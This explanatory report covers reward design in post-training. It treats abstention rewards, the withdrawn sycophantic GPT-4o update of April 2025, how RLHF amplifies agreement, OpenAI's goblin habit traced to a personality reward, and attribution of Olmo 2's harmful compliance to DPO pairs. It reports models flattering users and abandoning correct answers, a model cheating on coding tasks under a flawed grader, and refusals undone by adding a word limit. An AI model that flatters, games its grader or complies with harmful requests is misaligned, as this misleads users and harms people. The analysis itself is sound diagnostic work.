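In theory, developers can adjust how cautious a model is by changing the reward for abstaining. If right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining mean the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG with search results, Wei and colleagues found that the abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7% across these settings.

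Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found much less control when they trained three models and tested them without search on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards for abstaining, and a lower reward didn't always lead to more answers. One possible cause is that when every sampled response to a question is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from that question.

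One proposal is to train the model only for accuracy and leave the decision to abstain to separate software. The model always writes an answer, the software estimates the model's confidence in it, and the user sees the answer only if that confidence is above an adjustable threshold. One way to estimate confidence is to sample several answers and measure how much they differ in meaning, a measure called semantic entropy. Another is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

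To compare methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that each system answered the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain. The table gives average error rates on the questions answered. UCPO is a newer RL method designed to keep a model's answer rate from collapsing. TruthRL here uses a reward of 0 for abstaining.

| Method that trains abstention | Its error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
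|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The original model with a threshold made fewer errors than R-Tuning, so at that answer rate the special demonstrations were worse than no training. TruthRL did better than the original model, but mainly because its answers had improved. Semantic entropy chose which questions to withhold about equally well: the original model would have got 84.6% of its withheld questions wrong, compared with 84.3% of TruthRL's. The accuracy-trained model's small lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and it was slightly behind on the other two models.

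This makes it harder to credit RL with teaching a model to recognize when it knows something, as Schulman had hoped it would. Much of the information about what the model knows was already available from the original model, and training mostly improved the answers. However, the tests covered only short factual questions, and an external threshold can't easily remove one doubtful claim from a long biography.

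### About thirty examples

Schulman has also described a case in which a few examples were enough. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. His team wrote examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. He recalled "something like 30 examples", though he wasn't sure of the number. They worked even when mixed with all the other training data, and the model also stopped overclaiming abilities that the examples didn't mention.

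This is a recollection without published measurements, but it fits his earlier argument. The people writing the examples knew that ChatGPT couldn't send email, so they could write a correct demonstration without testing what facts the model had stored. The same demonstration becomes wrong once a developer connects the model to an email account.

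## User ratings as a training signal: the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can rate any answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are plentiful, cost little to collect, and come from people with real questions. But Schulman warned that labellers tend to prefer convincing answers when they can't check the claims. This applies at least as much to users, who often ask because they don't know the answer and may be hoping to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on these ratings. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

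Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI described the incident in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the background instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

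OpenAI trains its models by RL with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

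This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish the reward weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time. It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first post describes them as a regular part of training, while the second calls the reward "additional". The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before.

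### Why the release went ahead

The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests, including offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests focused on malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. But the test partly relied on the same signal that needed checking. If training rewards answers that are likely to get a thumbs up, the new model should get more thumbs up in a test, whether its answers are better or just more flattering.

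The only warning came from staff who try out each model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

### How a second reward can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user has written a furious resignation letter and asks whether to send it tonight. A careful answer suggests waiting until morning, and a flattering one praises the user's courage and says to send it. The primary reward is 2.0 for the careful answer and 1.2 for the flattering one. A second reward, trained on user ratings, is 0.5 for the careful answer and 2.5 for the flattering one. The total reward is the primary reward plus $w$ times the second.

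The last column shows the result of the reweighting formula from the InstructGPT pipeline, with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ and a starting model that gives the flattering answer 10% of the time.

| Weight $w$ of the ratings reward | Careful answer | Flattering answer | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10% |
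| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 86% |

The flattering answer scores higher than the careful one once $w$ passes 0.4. Even at 0.2, where the careful answer still scores higher, the model flatters about seven times as often as it would without the ratings, because the primary reward no longer suppresses flattery as strongly.

Similar arithmetic shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. The careful answer starts with a lead of 0.8. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.3, any one of them leaves it at 0.5, but all three together put the careful answer 0.1 behind.

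### Meta's heart reactions

Meta ran a comparable experiment and published the weight it gave each reward. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and only the weight of the hearts varied. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so training traded the rewards off across prompts instead of summing them for each answer.

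In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight rose, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which somewhat overstates these results. When the researchers read the answers, the change they noticed most was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

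The hearts reward also penalised justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the reward model's training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. Because the experiment changed only one weight, it is better evidence than OpenAI's posts that a reward for user approval can displace other goals, though it didn't measure sycophancy.

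### Biased raters, a faulty reward model and strong optimisation

A model can become sycophantic because raters like flattery, because the reward model scores flattery higher than raters would, or because RL trains the model towards responses with those inflated scores. These errors can occur separately, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how they combine.

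Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the user is wrong. In the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If the starting model agrees 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2, RL raises the rate to 23%, even though the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly.

A reward model may also learn to favour agreement too broadly, even from good labels. Many users' claims are true, and raters are right to prefer answers that agree with them. If the reward model generalises from those cases, it might score the agreeing answer a full point higher when the user is wrong, as if 73% of raters preferred it. The same RL would then raise agreement to 94%.

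Optimisation can make a model agree with users more often even when the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 10% of the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.2, but the tenth is charming and scores 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.48. With a strong drift penalty ($\beta = 5$), training lowers agreement slightly, to 9%. Agreement rises to 11% at $\beta = 1$, 39% at 0.5, and nearly 100% at 0.2, where almost all the answers are the charming one.

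Shapira and colleagues give the general rule. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree before training, the change in that share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ the same average over correcting ones, and $Z$ the average over all answers. Agreement rises whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so comparing average rewards can miss the problem. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, which leaves training less to amplify. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common.

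### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the collection of human preference labels mentioned earlier. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression to the human choices:

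$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the feature's effect. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices, though not always the top one. The effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else equal.

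A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred an answer that persuasively agreed with the misconception to one that simply corrected it 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was especially hard because another reward model had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

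During Claude 2's RL, some kinds of sycophancy increased, such as praising a text more when the user claimed to like it. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced other kinds. Some sycophancy was present before RL began, so preference training can't have been the only cause.

Agreement is often the right response, but Sharma and colleagues' regression didn't separate true beliefs from false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an LLM judge to label the validity of users' claims in three datasets and to score how strongly each response agreed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

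| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which is evidence against the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is the most important exception for the GPT-4o case. Its raters are members of the public comparing answers to their own questions, while the other two use recruited annotators, so it is closer to thumbs ratings. Its raters also show the strongest preference for agreement when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter.

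### Sycophancy from pairs that don't reward it

As described earlier, sycophancy rose in Olmo 3 after DPO even without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also reports a test of whether the data favoured agreement in general. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so by this measure the labels favoured correction.

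Most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate at which the 7B model abandoned correct answers from 12.5% to 21.3%, compared with 31.6% after DPO. Six other methods that learn from contrasts raised it at least as much as DPO did. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) supports the idea that harmless-looking pairs can increase sycophancy. It took 25,000 pairs from an existing set of 740,000, selecting those whose chosen response became relatively more likely when a model was instructed to be sycophantic. DPO on those pairs increased sycophancy more than DPO on randomly selected pairs.

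Some of Olmo 3's sycophancy was already there before DPO. The figures above come from objections such as "Are you sure?", which offer no alternative. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. It found that dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained one, including those with only SFT.

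### Changing the tests and the reward

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with behaviour, including personality and hallucination, block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an opt-in trial phase. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show that by October 2025 it had added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions or mania.

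OpenAI's first post also proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, since the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. This might not help, because if flattery keeps people coming back, a reward based on retention could also favour it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a dispute, yet they trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

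According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training.

| Model | Sycophancy score, fixed conversations (lower is better) | Change in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
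| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | not given |

These are large improvements over the GPT-4o version in use at the time, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new reward. A model trained against a sycophancy grader may learn to avoid only the forms of flattery that the grader recognises, and a similar grader would then overstate the improvement. The live results, which OpenAI called preliminary, make it less likely that the gains were confined to the test conversations.

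The grader's instructions can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an LLM judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and with matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to cause it.

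Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RL. When there are only two possible answers, the penalty equals the amount by which the agreeing answer outscores the other. A developer would still need a way to tell when the user is wrong to avoid penalizing justified agreement.

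### Sycophancy rates in late 2026

Sycophancy remains common, but no single rate describes it because the tests measure different things. Lee reports on research, published in March 2026, in which 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endorsed users' conduct 49 percentage points more often than people did. In about 2,000 disputes where most Reddit commenters had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

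*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports how often a range of open models abandoned a correct answer to a factual question. The table shows the rates for some of them.

| Model | User objects without giving an alternative | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |
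| Olmo 3 7B | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |

Leading commercial models, which are much larger than these, have the same problem. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back. Science journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses, including sycophancy, had grown worse.

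ChatGPT's memory of a user may also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen cases in which it did, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in tests of 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

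## How a reward for one personality spread goblins through ChatGPT's answers

A year after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to a reward. ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. This did much less harm than flattery, but OpenAI could easily follow the habit from one model to the next by counting the creature words. It described the investigation in *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

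### From a verbal tic to one personality

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates.

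GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which OpenAI applied through a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the word had just become more popular online.

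The prompt explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical comparisons. It doesn't explain as well why goblins became more common with each release, and OpenAI suspected that the increase came from the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

### Comparing responses to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

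Suppose a model is asked why a program runs slowly. In this invented example, an answer citing a background process scores 6.0, and one citing "a little goblin eating your memory" scores 6.8. The uplift for that pair is the difference, 0.8. A simple average across all tasks could be distorted, because fantasy stories mention goblins more often and the reward might score stories higher for unrelated reasons. Comparing responses to the same task avoids this.

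However, the responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, which is what the reward was meant to favour. OpenAI could have tested the word itself by replacing "goblin" with something plainer and scoring the response again, but it doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't give the size of the uplift. If the scores were unrelated to the words, responses containing them would score higher in about half the datasets by chance, so 76.2% is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

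RL rewards whole responses, so it would have made goblins more common whether the reward favoured the word itself or whimsy in general. The distinction matters more for the repair, because if the reward favours whimsy in general, the model may just replace a word removed from the data with another whimsical one.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so the audit didn't explain the remaining third of goblin mentions. The researchers then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

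In an invented example, training quadruples the share of responses with goblins, from 2% to 8% among Nerdy responses and from 0.025% to 0.1% among other responses. Even at 0.1%, the other responses would contain about a third of all the goblins, because they make up 97.5% of the total. OpenAI also found that about a third of the goblins were in other responses.

A reward's effects can spread like this because the same parameters produce the answers under every prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others, and the Nerdy reward did nothing to discourage the word elsewhere. Developers sometimes hope for this kind of spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study whether good behaviour rewarded in some settings carries over to others in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

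Given the audit, the Nerdy reward is the most likely cause. But OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without that reward, so something else in the same training run could have raised both rates.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used SFT to train the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, and varied only the system prompt paired with them. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others.

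Training with other prompts confined the goblin habit to those prompts. After training with the first sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt, for example, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that sentence than without it. On its own, this result would suggest that a habit learned under the Nerdy personality should have stayed confined to it.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences its answers under every prompt. Training changes this shared persona more when the training prompt is close to it. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, habits learned under closer prompts tended to spread more, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

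Earlier training also made a large difference:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first column of rates uses the distinctive prompts in every row. Once the model had learned the habit without a system prompt, more training under a distinctive prompt also increased it elsewhere. The same may have happened with ChatGPT if its ordinary training data already contained goblins. RL may also spread habits more readily than SFT. Zhao and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B on coding tasks with a flawed grader, always with a prompt that described an expert programmer. The trained model cheated on 49.8% of tasks under that prompt and on 42% to 55% under three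 others.

### The feedback loop

When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This suggested a second way for the habit to spread, through the reuse of model outputs as demonstrations. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. RL rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain an unusual word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
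4. Developers use some of those rollouts as SFT data.
5. SFT makes the model even more likely to use the word.

The demonstrations don't have to include the Nerdy prompt, so training on them can spread a habit from that one personality to the default assistant. The next model would then start RL with a higher rate of that habit.

An invented calculation shows how quickly this could grow. Suppose goblins appear needlessly in 1 of every 10,000 responses at first, and RL triples the rate in every generation of models. A share $s$ of each new model's SFT data comes from the previous model's rollouts, and the rest comes from sources with the original rate. If SFT reproduces the rate in its data exactly, and $g_n$ is the number of goblin responses per 10,000 after the $n$th model's training, then

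$$g_{n+1}=3\big(s\,g_n+(1-s)\big)$$

with $g_1=3$.

| Model generation | No rollouts reused | 20% of SFT data | 50% of SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 17.3 |

With 20% reuse, the rate levels off at 6. With 50%, it keeps growing, because each goblin response leads to 1.5 in the next generation (half of 3). In this example, the threshold for continued growth is one-third reuse.

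GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did in its non-Nerdy responses. The loop would explain this, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may also have contributed. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the goblin examples came from earlier models' rollouts, and it didn't measure the effect of the SFT data separately.

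### What each repair could reach

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. This worked immediately because it changed the prompts in use, but it did not change the model's parameters. It could remove at most the two thirds of goblin mentions that came from Nerdy.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. In the invented example with 50% reuse, removing the reward after the third model would lower the rate from 10.5 to 5.8 in the fourth and 3.4 in the fifth, because the reused rollouts would still contain goblins. Filtering every goblin out of those rollouts would give a rate of 1.5 if the reward stayed and 0.5 if it was also removed.

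These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. As soon as employees tested it in Codex, they noticed its tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted the day before OpenAI published its explanation, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appears twice in a base prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). For users who wanted the goblins back, OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line of the prompt containing the word "goblins".

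A prompt can hold back a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted 100% of them. An instruction to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. Another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, still cheated 53.6% of the time when the prompt told it not to. A ban on a short list of words is probably easier to follow than either instruction, but OpenAI gives no figures for how well its ban worked.

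Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine a habit to the training prompt. They trained on a mix of the goblin demonstrations and answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. In Llama, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 5.4%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.7%. Adding ordinary answers might therefore let a developer keep an unusual personality without spreading its habits, provided those answers come from a model that doesn't already have the habits.

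They tried a related method in RL, penalising the model when its answers without a system prompt drifted from its original ones. Cheating fell to almost zero, including under the prompt used in training. Suppressing cheating is desirable, but the same penalty might also suppress a personality that the developer wants to keep.

### What a word filter removes

OpenAI also found tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons when it searched the SFT data, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that deleted every example with "frog" would have removed more good examples than bad ones. If 200 of 1,000 frog examples were tics, the filter would delete 800 useful examples along with them.

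OpenAI doesn't describe its filter in detail. A simple filter might delete any training example that contains a listed creature word, and some invented cases show where that goes wrong.

| Training example | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "A goblin in your cache is hoarding old files" | Deleted | Yes |
| A summary of Christina Rossetti's poem *Goblin Market* | Deleted | No |
| Advice on keeping pigeons off a balcony | Deleted | No |
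| "An imp in your cache is hoarding old files" | Kept | No |

A filter that matches strings of letters instead of whole words can do far more damage. It will delete every example that contains "progress" because that word includes "ogre", and every example that contains "controller" because it includes "troll".

Even a correct match may delete a good explanation because of one silly metaphor. Editing the metaphor would save the rest, much as Meta edited some examples with too many exclamation marks. An LLM judge could also check whether the creature is relevant to the question. OpenAI's Codex instruction makes an exception for relevant creatures, which a word list can't do. The judge would take more compute than a word list, but it would only need to check examples that contain a listed word.

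A word filter or a count of the word would also miss the habit when it shows up in a picture. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a picture that GPT-5.5 made out of text characters for Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had asked for a unicorn, but the result looked more like a goblin.

### Later models

OpenAI published its post before the repairs could be tested on a model trained after them. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced new models to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published figures on how often these models mention goblins, so it isn't known how well the repairs worked.

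## Tracing harmful compliance in Olmo 2 to its preference pairs

OpenAI could trace the goblins by searching for a word. Most unwanted behaviours have no such marker, so developers need another way to find the data that causes them. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested it in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They used Olmo 2 7B, which DPO had made more likely to carry out harmful requests. The Allen Institute for AI had published the preference pairs and the checkpoints from before and after DPO, so the researchers could rank the pairs, edit the set and repeat the training.

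### Refusals that a formatting instruction undid

The SFT checkpoint refused the harmful requests. The DPO checkpoint also refused them when they stood alone, but it often complied if the user added an instruction about the form of the response, such as a word limit. For one request, it complied in 0 of 100 attempts without a word limit and in 95 of 100 with a word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took 120 such prompts from it, generated 100 responses to each and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and even more sharply in the 32B version of Olmo 2. It also rose on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts.

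Ordinary safety tests barely showed the change. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's report on these models, the 7B model's average safety score fell from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO. Something similar may have happened in the next generation. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B increased during SFT and decreased during DPO.

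RL can have this effect too, and so rarely at first that normal sampling misses it. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, gave Olmo 2 1B a harmful request with a word limit. Before RL it refused in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. To catch such changes early, they exaggerated them. If $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the scores the two checkpoints give to each possible next token, they sampled from

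$$\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

with $\alpha$ set to 20 in this test. After 5% of the RL run, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the exaggerated model complied once in 25. This helps to find a behaviour, though not to measure how common it is.

### From two checkpoints to a ranked list

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xiao and Aranguri represented both the change in behaviour and each preference pair as a difference between activations, then looked for pairs whose difference pointed in a similar direction to the change.

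They started with 8,000 harmful requests written by Grok 4, a model from xAI, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO checkpoint, and only with the added instructions, wrote anything harmful. For each of these they passed both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations in layer 20 over the tokens. Using one checkpoint to read both responses means that the difference comes from the texts and not from changes in the network. Subtracting and then averaging over the 150 requests gives a single vector:

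$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[\bar a(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-\bar a(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\Big]$$

Here $\bar a(x,y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The researchers call $v$ a probe, although it is only an average difference and not a trained classifier. Each preference pair gets a vector of its own, chosen minus rejected, and a score equal to its cosine similarity with the probe:

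$$d=\bar a(x,y^+)-\bar a(x,y^-),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{v\cdot d}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, the first higher when a response complies with a harmful request and the second higher when it is long. For one request, the SFT response has activations (1, 1) and the DPO response has (6, 3), a difference of (5, 2). For another, they have (0, 2) and (3, 6), a difference of (3, 4). The probe is the average of these differences, (4, 3), which has length 5.

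| Invented preference pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harmful request, chosen complies, rejected refuses | (6, 4) | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 0.97 |
| B. Harmless question, chosen is longer | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 0.60 |
| C. Harmful request, chosen complies briefly, rejected refuses at length | (5, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, −3) | 0.28 |
| D. Harmful request, chosen refuses, rejected complies | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (−4, −2) | −0.98 |

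For pair A the calculation is (4 × 5 + 3 × 2) / (5 × 5.39) = 0.97. The harmless pair B outranks pair C because the DPO responses used to build the probe were longer as well as more compliant, so the probe reflects both properties. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a difference, so a pair at (0.5, 0.2) would score the same as pair A even though its two responses are nearly alike.

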